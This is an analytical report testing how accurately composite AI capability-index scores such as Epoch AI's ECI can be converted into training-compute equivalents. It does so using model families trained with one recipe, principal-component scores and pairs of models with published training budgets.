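# How well capability-index scores convert into training compute: tests against disclosed training runs and ablations

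## How an index score becomes a compute figure, and how to test it

Researchers measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100 per cent. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near the bottom and strong models all score near the top. A composite capability index avoids this problem by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the company Artificial Analysis publishes another, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII).

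An index score has no natural unit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the ECI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and allows only comparisons between models. One way to make a comparison more concrete is to restate it in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. More training compute generally makes a better model, and the relation is regular enough that people try to estimate from a score the compute that would have produced it. This estimate is called a compute equivalent. Estimates of how fast training methods improve rely on such figures, so their accuracy matters, but it can be tested only where somebody knows both the compute and the method.

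### Training compute and training recipes

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Few developers publish a measured total. The usual estimate for a language model is F ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test suite for methods of scaling analysis, explains the factor of six: each parameter takes about 2 FLOP per token when the model makes its prediction, and about 4 more in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

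That holds for a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only part of the network, so N has to be the number of active parameters. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion for each token, N is 10 billion. The rule also omits a term, included in the fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench*, that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. By simple arithmetic, this term adds about a sixth to the compute figure for a network of ordinary proportions when that length equals the layer width. That error is small compared with the others in these estimates.

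Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in capability because their developers used different training recipes. A recipe is everything about training except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), the data and the procedure. A post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter measures a better recipe by the compute it saves. If the new recipe reaches a given capability with a fifth of the compute, the efficiency gain is 5, and the model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by 5. Two other papers use "effective compute" in senses that don't bear on index scores. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also multiplies by the gains from better hardware and growing investment, which gives roughly tenfold growth a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses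 the term for the research labour that a stock of chips supplies when it runs finished models.

The compute-equivalent gain makes the same idea measurable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it by comparing the performance of two models trained with the same compute F, one with an improvement and one without. If the unimproved version would need an estimated compute F′ to match the improved one, the gain is F′/F. For a change in the training recipe, the cleanest evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one part of the recipe and holds the rest fixed.

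The size of such a gain depends on the benchmark. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was equivalent to a roughly 5-fold increase in compute on science and engineering benchmarks, and a more than 67-fold increase on mathematics benchmarks. They relied on other people's published results, so many of their figures are lower bounds, and they say that they do not have high confidence in each one. Even so, a spread that wide makes it risky to compare a single gain with a single index score.

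### From benchmark results to a capability score

The statistical model behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its first equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where score(m, b) is the result of model m on benchmark b, between 0 and 1. C_m is the capability of the model and D_b the difficulty of the benchmark, both on one scale. The slope α_b governs how sharply results rise as capability passes difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.

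Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using any data on training compute. The results alone do not determine the scale, because multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by a constant and dividing the slopes by it gives the same predictions. So they set one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, to difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65.

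For the published ECI, Epoch AI now fits the same equation by Bayesian methods, which give each model a range of plausible scores, and rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to its *Methodology* page. Its *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current fit, and requires at least four benchmark results for a model to get a score. Where Epoch AI has results for one model at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking before the answer, it uses the highest result on each benchmark. A reasoning model's score therefore reflects the computation used in answering as well as in training, while F counts only the training.

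### From a capability score to compute

Compute enters with the second equation of Ho and colleagues:

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute in FLOP, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the number of capability units gained for each unit rise in ln F with the recipe held fixed. The constant b stands for the quality of the recipe, so a higher b gives a higher C at the same F. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Each family's slope comes from a line fitted to capability against log compute, and the average of the three slopes is 0.168 capability units.

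Now take a reference model with known compute F_ref and score C_ref, so that C_ref = k ln F_ref + b_ref. Another model has score C. Its compute equivalent E is the compute at which the reference recipe would reach that score, which means C = k ln E + b_ref. Subtract the first line from the second and b_ref drops out, leaving C − C_ref = k ln(E/F_ref), or

E = F_ref × exp((C − C_ref)/k)

The arbitrary units of the capability scores don't affect the conversion to compute, provided that the scores and the slope come from the same fit. Doubling every score also doubles the fitted k, so the exponent stays the same.

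With k at 0.168, ten times the compute raises the score by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 capability units. GPT-5 (high) scores 1.05 units above GPT-4. Since 1.05 / 0.168 = 6.25 and exp(6.25) is about 520, GPT-4's recipe would need about 520 times GPT-4's training compute to reach GPT-5's score. Neither the 0.39 nor the 520 appears in the paper; both are calculated from its numbers.

This example illustrates the conversion but doesn't test it. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of either model, and the recipes differ in ways outsiders do not know, so there is no true figure to compare with the 520. Some unknown part of the 520 comes from GPT-5's better recipe, so it does not mean that GPT-5 used 520 times as much compute.

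The result is sensitive to small errors because the conversion is exponential. An error of 0.1 units in the score difference changes the result by a factor of 1.8. The slopes of the single LLaMA families run from 0.12 to 0.20, and at those extremes the same gap converts to about 6,300 and 190 times the compute, respectively. Uncertainty in the scores has a comparable effect. Epoch AI's table of frontier scores puts GPT-4 at 126.19 on the ECI scale, with a 90 per cent interval from 120.78 to 130.06. If the two anchor models are treated as the same entries in both fits, one capability unit equals about 24 ECI points. With this rough conversion, the gap is about 380 times the compute at the central score and ranges from about 150 to 1,500 times across the interval, a tenfold spread that excludes uncertainty in k.

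The formula assumes that k is constant, so that a given number of capability units means the same multiple of compute everywhere on the scale. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that modelling assumptions dictate the intervals of the ECI, much as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increment as the step from 115 to 130. Robustness checks by Ho and colleagues give the objection some support. They replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, and the two versions did about equally well in cross-validation (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.864 and 0.868), so this comparison can't be used to choose between them. But the curves are much alike in their middle stretch, where most of the information lies, so the error may be small for models of similar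 strength and larger for models far apart. Whether k is constant is an empirical question. It could also vary with the recipe, if some improvements save more compute at larger scales, and Ho and colleagues say that they lacked the data to check.

### Two tests and an error factor

Two models that share a recipe have the same b, so exp((C₁ − C₂)/k) should equal their compute ratio, F₁/F₂. Checking this requires no reference model and no estimate of how good the recipe is. It tests only whether k fits this recipe over this range and whether the scores are precise enough to use.

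If the recipes differ in a known way, E/F, the model's compute equivalent divided by the compute it actually used, should equal the compute-equivalent gain measured separately, for example by ablation. From the equations above, E/F = exp((b − b_ref)/k), which is the new recipe's efficiency gain implied by the index. This is the more demanding and more interesting test, because people mostly use compute equivalents to compare models with different recipes.

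In both cases the error factor is the predicted ratio divided by the true ratio, so a perfect prediction gives 1. Suppose a developer trained two models with the same recipe, the larger with 10 times the compute of the smaller. Predicting a ratio of 20 gives an error factor of 2, and predicting 5 gives 0.5, which is an equally large error in the opposite direction.

An error factor means little without the true compute ratio, because the same error in k has a larger effect at larger ratios. If the true slope for some recipe is 20 per cent below the k used in the conversion, a true ratio of r is estimated as r to the power 0.8. The error factor is then about 0.63 at a ratio of 10, 0.40 at 100 and 0.25 at 1,000. For two models of nearly equal compute, the error factor will be close to 1 whatever slope is assumed, provided the scores are not too noisy.

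### What can count as the true figure

The compute figures used in the test must be independent of the index. The best evidence comes from disclosed runs, for which the developer has published parameters and training tokens or a total count of operations, and from controlled experiments, in which the researchers trained every model themselves. Outside estimates for closed models are much weaker evidence. An estimate inferred from the model's benchmark results would be useless, because the test would then compare the index with itself.

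*A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) ranks the evidence it uses to reconstruct training compute from public releases. The study covers models of brain scans, but its ranking would suit language models just as well. It uses an official running total of FLOP if one exists. Otherwise, it multiplies the FLOP measured for one training example by the number of examples, and it ranks the metadata stored with the trained model above configuration files, code or the description in a paper. It never estimates compute from the parameter count alone.

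Even disclosed compute figures can be uncertain. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares its compute with that of several competitors and labels the 6ND figures "an estimate, not a measured total". The total for its own model includes pretraining, distillation (training on the outputs of another model) and fine-tuning, but leaves out reinforcement learning. For one competitor, it could count only a late stage of 1 trillion tokens. Its figures for the Qwen3.5 models assume the same 36 trillion tokens reportedly used for their predecessor, Qwen3. These choices may be sensible, but a compute ratio between two models from that chart could be well off even without any error from the index. On such data, an error factor of 1.3 should therefore not count against the conversion, and an error factor of 1.0 is not strong evidence for it.

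The second test uses a measured compute-equivalent gain as the ground truth. Most careful measurements of this gain use loss, the model's error in predicting text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), for example, fits a power law to the baseline model's loss over training, then inverts the fit to convert any loss value into a number of baseline training steps. The gain is the number of steps the baseline would have needed to reach the variant's loss, divided by the number of steps in the baseline's full run. The compute equivalent follows the same logic, with the index score in place of loss.

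A successful test on loss does not replace a test on an index. Loss depends on the text researchers measure it on, which is why that study computes a separate ratio for each dataset, whereas an index depends on answers to questions. Shifting the training data towards mathematics or code can raise benchmark results considerably while barely changing the loss on general web text, and so can later training stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. The loss-based gain and E/F would then differ, even though both measurements could be correct. They are more likely to agree for an architecture change that improves prediction on all kinds of text, but researchers would still have to run the benchmarks to check.

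### Why the choice of index matters

The AAII cannot directly replace the ECI in these formulas. It is an average of results on a set of benchmarks that Artificial Analysis changes between versions, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The average has no difficulty parameter, cannot exceed 100, and flattens as models approach the top of the component benchmarks.

Two benchmarks from Epoch AI's explanation of the ECI show how a plain average of scores flattens near the top. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a steep slope and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, has a shallow one. As a model goes from 140 to 150 on the ECI, its expected plain average on the two rises from about 32 to about 66 per cent. By the same formula, going from 170 to 180 raises the average only from about 94 to 97 per cent. If capability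 on the ECI scale is linear in log compute, the plain average cannot be, and no single k will convert it to compute over a wide range. Adding new benchmarks gives the average room to rise again, but makes it no longer comparable with earlier values.

The LessWrong essay *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* uses the AAII without a slope. It sorts models into bands of AAII score and tracks how the compute needed to reach a band falls over time. This avoids the constant-k assumption, but it doesn't give a compute equivalent for any particular model, which is the quantity under test.

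### Has anyone run the test?

The conversion from index score to compute has apparently not been tested from end to end. A limited search found no published study that converts index scores into compute for models with known training runs and reports the errors.

The idea of converting capability scores into compute predates the ECI. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) extracted capability scores from the benchmark results of 77 open models in 21 families and proposed restating them as the compute that a chosen reference family would need. Within families, the main score rose linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9, which supports the form of the second equation. This is weaker support for the conversion, because each family was allowed its own slope and intercept, and a family typically has only three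 to five models, few enough for a straight line to fit well easily. The paper's held-out tests measure how well the scores predict performance on harder tasks, not whether they can recover hidden compute figures.

Ho and colleagues check their scores in several ways. The ranking of models matches users' impressions, and the scores track the length of software tasks that models can complete, with an R² of 0.85. The check most closely related to compute is on the rate of progress. They find that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which they call broadly consistent with earlier work. But the earlier estimates collected in Epoch AI's newsletter have error bars running from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, so almost any slope would be consistent with them. Ho and colleagues do use known compute to fit k in the three LLaMA families, but they never test the fitted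 k on a family left out of the fit by comparing the predicted ratio with the true one.

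## Model families trained with one recipe at several sizes

Models in a family trained with one recipe should differ only in compute, though real families only come close to this. Ruan and colleagues list 1.0 trillion training tokens for each of Meta's two smaller LLaMA models and 1.4 trillion for each of the two larger ones, and between 2.4 and 4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models. They also warn that models in one family may differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Comparing models within a family is still much cleaner than comparing models from different developers.

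### Slopes by family

Ho and colleagues found slopes of 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and they count four models in each family. When they included distilled models, which they had initially excluded, a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, qualified with a slope of 0.15.

Llama 3.1 is an outlier with a low slope, meaning that capability rises little with added compute. Better recipes then have to account for more of the progress over time, and the implied rate of recipe improvement is well above earlier estimates. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low slope. Distilling the smaller models from the largest would bring their scores closer together, but to the researchers' knowledge Meta did not do this. They say they are more suspicious of the estimates from this family, but they kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it.

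Whether to include Llama 3.1 is a judgement call that matters a good deal. Without it, the average slope rises from 0.168 to 0.19, and the compute equivalent of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 falls from about 520 times to about 250 times. Estimates based on a single family's slope range from 190 times for Llama 2 to 6,300 times for Llama 3.1, with LLaMA at 340 and Qwen 2.5 at 1,100.

Lines fitted to so few models also predict poorly. Ruan and colleagues tried to predict the task results of large models from the compute of smaller models in the same family, and found that this typically takes at least five models. Even then, Qwen1.5 and OPT (an older Meta family) each gave accurate predictions on one task and poor ones on another.

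### Leaving one family out

A fairer test of k estimates it as the mean slope of two families, then uses it to predict the compute ratio between the smallest and largest models of the third from their score gap. The prediction can then be compared with the true ratio.

A first version of this test needs only the published slopes. Suppose two models in a family have a true compute ratio of r, and the family's own slope is k_f. Their index scores then differ by k_f ln r along the family's fitted line, and a conversion with slope k estimates their compute ratio as r^(k_f/k). For Llama 3.1, the true ratio is about 51 and the slope is 0.12. The other two families' slopes average 0.19, so a conversion using that average gives a ratio of 51^(0.12/0.19), or about 12.

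This version makes the method look better than it is, because it places every model exactly on its family's line. A stricter version can use Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which lists scores from a single fit for every size in the three families. The compute figures below come from the budgets in Ruan and colleagues, with two assumptions. The first is that Llama 2 34B, which is missing from their list, was trained on 2 trillion tokens like the other Llama 2 models. The second is that the three Llama 3.1 models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, as the two Llama 3 models in that list were, so the compute ratio between the largest and smallest is their parameter ratio, 405 billion to 8 billion.

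Refitting the lines to these scores gives slopes of 6.1 ECI points per unit of ln F for LLaMA, 7.0 for Llama 2 and 3.2 for Llama 3.1. All the predictions in the table are calculated from the two sources' figures and do not appear in either source.

| Family left out | True compute ratio | Predicted from the published slopes | Predicted from actual ECI scores | Error factor with actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
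| LLaMA, 7B to 65B | 13.6 | 19 | 22 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10 | 22 | 52 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | 51 | 12 | 6.8 | 0.13 |

Every error is larger when the conversion uses actual scores. It estimates Llama 2's tenfold range in training compute as about fiftyfold and Llama 3.1's fiftyfold range as about sevenfold, so it wrongly gives Llama 2 the wider range.

Part of the problem is scatter in the scores of individual models. Llama 2 34B used about 2.6 times the compute of the 13B model but scores less than one point higher, while the 70B model used only twice the compute of the 34B and scores another 10.6 points higher. With the mean slope of the other two families, these score gaps convert to compute ratios of 1.2 and 9.7. Fitting a line through the whole family averages out such jumps, but converting a single model's score does not. The published uncertainty suggests that jumps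 like these are not unusual. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, nearly seven points wide.

A few other families have both scores and disclosed budgets. The natural slope to use for them is 5.4 points, the mean of the three Meta families' slopes.

- Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, spans a true ratio of 60 between 7B and 180B, and the conversion gives 33.
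- For MPT, from the company MosaicML, the figures are 4.3 and 2.5.
- For Qwen 7B and 14B they are 2.5 and 3.3.
- The two sizes of Llama 3, the immediate predecessor of Llama 3.1, have a ratio of 8.8 that comes out at 2.7.
- Google's Gemma goes wrong in the other direction, with a true ratio of 3.5 and a prediction of 24.

Three of the five are within a factor of two, but two of those three involve ratios below five, where even a bad slope causes little error.

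Newer families with well-documented training would make better test cases, especially the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo and Alibaba's Qwen3. But this edition of the scores, which runs to September 2025, includes no Olmo models and only the largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-Max.

The refit also shows that, whatever the model family, a slope from one edition of the index should never be used to convert scores from another. At roughly 24 ECI points per capability unit, the new slopes correspond to about 0.25, 0.29 and 0.13, so two of the three are far above the published 0.18 and 0.20. The two fits use different sets of models and benchmarks, and they evidently space out the weaker models differently. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly with each refit, and slight shifts can change a compute equivalent substantially. In the scores of *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 (high) leads GPT-4 by 23.9 points,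 which at the mean slope of 5.4 is equivalent to about 80 times the compute, compared with 520 times using the paper's scores and slope.

### Compute equivalents from principal components

Ruan and colleagues derive compute equivalents differently, and their published formulas allow a second test on largely separate data. They take the results of base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, on eight standard benchmarks and use principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of results that capture most of the variation between models. Three combinations capture about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first alone captures nearly 80 per cent. The first is close to a general average, the second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

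The three component scores of model m form a vector S_m. To predict a particular task, Ruan and colleagues fit a weighted sum

P_m = β·S_m + α

and pass it through an S-curve to get the expected accuracy. Within a single family f, P should rise in a straight line with log compute, so that P_m = w_f log C_m + b_f, where C_m is the model's training compute. They estimate w_f and b_f from a reference family, Llama 2, and solve for the compute that Llama 2's recipe would need to match any other model:

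log C̄_m = (P_m − b_f) / w_f

This is the compute equivalent with P in place of the index score. But the weights β are specific to one task, so a model has a separate Llama 2 equivalent for each task being predicted.

They validated their formulas carefully by holding out whole groups of models. For most tasks, they fitted the formulas on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested them on 30 larger ones. For tasks in which a model acts as an agent over many steps, they held out the best-performing tenth of models, including GPT-4. They published the formulas in May 2024 and later tested them on 20 models released afterward, including Llama 3.1 405B.

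On these tests, the component scores generally predicted performance better than training compute or model size did. The reported errors were moderate. The pre-registered formula for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was "a bit off" when models answered without written-out reasoning. In a harder split of the agent tasks, which held out a fifth of the models, the formulas somewhat underestimated the strongest models' performance.

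These errors are all in accuracy, measured as mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1. A small error in accuracy can correspond to a large error in compute, depending on where the model sits on the S-curve. With the formula for GSM8K with written-out reasoning, an error of 5 percentage points corresponds to a factor of about 1.25 in compute for a model at 50 per cent accuracy, and about 1.9 for one at 90 per cent. With the flatter formula for direct answers, the factors are about 1.5 and 3.2.

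The missing compute test can be calculated from the formulas, benchmark results and training budgets that Ruan and colleagues publish. The next table applies their two GSM8K formulas to the smallest and largest model in several families, and gives the ratio of the two Llama 2 equivalents. Neither formula uses GSM8K scores as an input. The conversion uses compute data only from the Llama 2 family, so the rows for other families are predictions of compute.

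| Family | True compute ratio | Formula for direct answers | Formula for written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B (reference) | 10 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| LLaMA, 7B to 65B | 13.6 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen, 7B to 72B | 12.9 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen1.5, 0.5B to 72B | 180 | 153 | 49 |
| Yi, 6B to 34B | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Gemma, 2B to 7B | 3.5 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| MPT, 7B to 30B | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
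| Pythia, 70M to 12B | 171 | 11 | 1.2 |

Apart from Pythia, these results are more accurate than the ECI's. The formula for direct answers is within a factor of 2.7 for all six remaining families, and the other formula is within 3.7. Most of the errors are underestimates. One likely reason for the greater accuracy is that all the models are base models tested on the same benchmarks under mostly standardised conditions, whereas the ECI combines whatever results exist for each model.

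The method stops working for Pythia, a set of small research models from EleutherAI. Its models score about 25 per cent on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, whether they have 70 million parameters or 12 billion. Random guessing would give the same score. The formula for written-out reasoning puts its heaviest weight on MMLU, so its result barely changes across the 171-fold difference in compute.

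The Qwen1.5 row shows how the result depends on the task. The same two models, with the same benchmark results, differ by a factor of 153 or 49, depending on which version of GSM8K the formula was built to predict. A composite index removes this variation by using one set of weights for every model, but those weights aren't necessarily the right ones for compute.

Both methods overestimate the compute ratio for Gemma. They use the same compute figures for that family, so I would check those figures before suspecting either index. If Google trained the 2B model on fewer tokens than the listed 6 trillion, the true ratio is higher and the error is smaller.

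### Why Llama 3.1 falls short

If ECI scores rose with compute at the mean slope of LLaMA and Llama 2, the 405B model would score about 26 points above the 8B model. The actual gap is 12.5 points. Of the 13-point shortfall, 9 points come from the step from 70B to 405B, where 5.8 times the compute adds only 2.5 points.

Uneven training of the small models is a natural suspect. At 15 trillion tokens, the 8B model saw about 1,900 tokens per parameter and the 405B model only 37. But this should have made the slope steeper. In the usual scaling law, which Ruan and colleagues give as

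L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

the loss L falls as either the parameters N or the tokens D increase, each with diminishing returns. A small network trained on an enormous amount of text has nearly exhausted the second term, and more parameters would have used the same compute better. The 8B model should therefore be weak for its compute, and the gap to the 405B model unusually wide. The older families had the same imbalance in a milder form, with about 150 tokens per parameter for the smallest LLaMA and 21 for the largest.

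Post-training could explain part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's table lists instruction-tuned models for Llama 3.1 but base models for LLaMA and Llama 2, and if tuning helps small models more than large ones, it will flatten the slope. The budgets and results in Ruan and colleagues offer a partial check because they cover the base versions of Llama 3. Their two GSM8K formulas put the compute ratio of the 70B and 8B models between 3 and 5.5, allowing for a gain of up to 15 percentage points on one of the inputs, the science test ARC Challenge. The true ratio is 8.8, so a good part of the shortfall is present before any instruction tuning, at least in Llama 3.

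Distillation can raise scores enough to explain the missing points. DeepSeek's distilled version of a 70B Llama model scores 136.4, about 11 points above Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B. But if Meta distilled only the 8B model without disclosing it, that would explain only the 4 points missing from the lower step. To explain the rest, distillation must also have raised the 70B model's score by about 9 points, and there is no evidence of that.

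Alternatively, the 405B model may be weak for its size. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* calls it one of the models "widely believed" to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithmic efficiency. If so, the family doesn't really share one recipe, and the problem is with the test case. I don't put much weight on this comment because it reports a general impression, which people may have formed from the same discrepancy between benchmark results and compute that needs explaining.

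Benchmark ceilings are harder to dismiss. Llama 3.1 8B already scores 82 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 11 per cent for LLaMA 7B. On a much harder test built from mock mathematics olympiad papers, the three Llama 3.1 sizes score 3, 4 and 10 per cent. The old tests seem too easy for the larger Llama 3.1 models, and the new ones too hard. An S-curve should allow for this, but with wider uncertainty. It will be biased, though, if faulty questions keep even a perfect model below 100 per cent, because the curve then treats a model at the real ceiling as if it could still improve. Epoch AI now rescales results to correct for this, but only on benchmarks whose error rates have been measured.

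I doubt that Llama 3.1 is a special case, because the gain per doubling of compute also shrinks as models get larger in some other families. If k were constant, every doubling would add the same number of points. In LLaMA, successive steps up in size add 4.8, 4.5 and 3.0 points per doubling. In Falcon, they add 4.9 and then 2.4. Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, has six sizes from 0.5B to 32B, and its steps add 12.4, 4.9, 3.7, 3.4 and 2.4 points if all six saw the same number of tokens. Llama 3.1 continues the decline with 3.2 and 1.0. At about the same level of capability, Qwen2.5 72B gains only 1.1 points per doubling over the 32B version, again assuming equal tokens. Llama 2 is the exception, with steps of 7.8, 0.6 and 10.2 that look more like noise than a trend.

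On this reading, the slope falls as models get stronger, and Llama 3.1 has the lowest slope because it covers the highest part of the scale. I can't tell from these scores whether the cause is the benchmarks or a real diminishing return to compute. Several of the steps are also smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, so this conclusion is tentative. But if it is right, an average slope taken mostly from weak models will understate the compute needed to cross a gap between strong ones. The 520 for GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then be too low, and the 80 would be too low by more.

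## Pairs of models with published training budgets

For some pairs of models with different recipes, published budgets give the true compute ratio. If the newer model used compute F, the older one used F_ref, and the newer one leads by ΔC on the index, the efficiency gain left to the newer recipe is

G = exp(ΔC/k) × F_ref/F

The term exp(ΔC/k) is the compute ratio implied by the index, and F_ref/F comes from the budgets alone. Every slope k gives some gain G, so without a separate measurement of G, a pair can only show whether that gain is believable. The choice of k matters little when two models have similar scores, because exp(ΔC/k) is then close to 1. If they used the same compute but score far apart, the estimate of G depends entirely on k.

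The scores below come from two editions of Epoch AI's ECI, one running to September 2025 and the other to December 2025. Both scores in each pair come from the same edition. The mean slope of the three Llama families is 5.4 points per unit of ln F in the September edition, and the same refit gives 5.7 in the December edition. Because the slope may fall as models get stronger, the last column uses 3.2, the slope of Llama 3.1 in both editions. The implied ratios and gains are this report's own calculations and do not appear in the sources.

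| Newer and older model | Edition | Compute, newer and older (FLOP) | Score lead | Ratio implied by index | Gain at mean slope | Gain at slope 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B | Sept. | 3.3 × 10²⁴, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 | 2.2 | 26 | 44 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen2.5-72B | Dec. | 4.8 × 10²⁴, 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 10.1 | 5.9 | 10 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-120b, InstructGPT 175B | Dec. | 3.0 × 10²⁴, 3.2 × 10²³ | 35.1 | 470 | 49 | 6,000 |
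| Chinchilla, Gopher | Dec. | 5.9 × 10²³, 5.0 × 10²³ | 6.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5 (high), Grok 4 | Sept. | about 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 10 | 16 |

The compute figures vary in quality. For the DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen, Chinchilla and Gopher models, the developers published parameter and training-token counts. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI published the parameter count and the hours of chip time but no exact token count. The InstructGPT figure is the pretraining budget of GPT-3, which OpenAI fine-tuned to make InstructGPT. Only outside estimates are available for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

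### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token. It was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 11.5 times as much compute, but DeepSeek-V3 scores higher. DeepSeek-V3 also scores higher on an equal-weight average compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, with 94.1 against 86 for Llama 3.1 405B.

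Most of the implied gain of 26 comes from the budgets. Changing the slope from 5.4 to 3.2 raises the gain only to 44, so the pair is weak evidence about which slope is right.

Uncertainty in the scores matters more. The central score of Llama 3.1 405B has been stable, at 128.07 in the September edition, 127.72 in the December edition and 128 on Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page. But Epoch AI gives an interval of 114.66 to 131.02 for the December score. If the September score is equally uncertain, the implied gain ranges from about 14 to 290. That range is probably too wide, because errors in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shift both models' scores together. The published intervals don't show by how much.

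The 26-fold gain is easier to believe as a difference between two particular recipes, one of which was inefficient for its time. It is not believable as a measure of progress over the five months between the releases, since it would amount to about 2,000-fold a year. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model from September 2024, helps to split the gain into two steps. Training its 72 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, and the model scores 1.6 points higher than Llama in the September edition. Its implied gain over Llama 3.1 405B is 6.6-fold, which leaves a 3.9-fold gain for DeepSeek-V3 over Qwen2.5-72B.

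A dense model released two months after Llama 3.1 405B already shows a large gain over it, so the switch from a dense network to a mixture of experts can account for only part of the 26. This gain fits the suspicion that the 405B model is weak for its size, but it also fits an index that compresses differences between strong models. This pair of models isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

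The implied gain also depends on which version of a model is scored. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 uses the same pretrained network with new post-training, and it scores 3.8 points higher than the original. Pairing the update, rather than the original, with Llama 3.1 405B doubles the implied gain to 52, though the published compute barely changes. An analyst can unknowingly combine one version's score with another's budget, especially since the December edition lists only the update under the name DeepSeek-V3.

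### Two generations of Qwen

Alibaba developed both Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which removes some of the differences between developers. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3.3 billion of them per token, and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. With a 10 per cent allowance for post-training on both models, Qwen3-30B-A3B used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh of the roughly 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for Qwen2.5-72B.

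The two base models perform about equally well on the benchmarks that Alibaba published. If they are equally capable, ΔC is zero and the gain is about 11 whatever the slope. With its reasoning mode on, the newer model clearly beats the older one, so the full gain should be larger.

Part of that lead comes from compute used in answering. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million output tokens on the AAII benchmarks, against 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. But at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the seven times longer output still took only about a third as much compute, because the newer model has far fewer active parameters. On this rough count, which leaves out the extra compute for attention over long texts, the newer model needs less compute both to train and to run.

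The pair also provides a check on estimates of annual progress. At 57-fold a year, one of the faster estimates, an elevenfold saving takes about seven months, which matches the gap between the releases. At 16-fold a year, it takes a little over ten months. The comparison seems to favor the faster rate, but a different pair from the same two families could give a different answer. These two models make a natural pair because both were among the most compute-efficient of their time.

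None of this tests the index, because neither edition of the ECI has a score for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The AAII is hard to use instead, because a score for that model from an earlier version of the AAII would not be comparable with the 16 that *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives Qwen2.5-72B on version 4.0.

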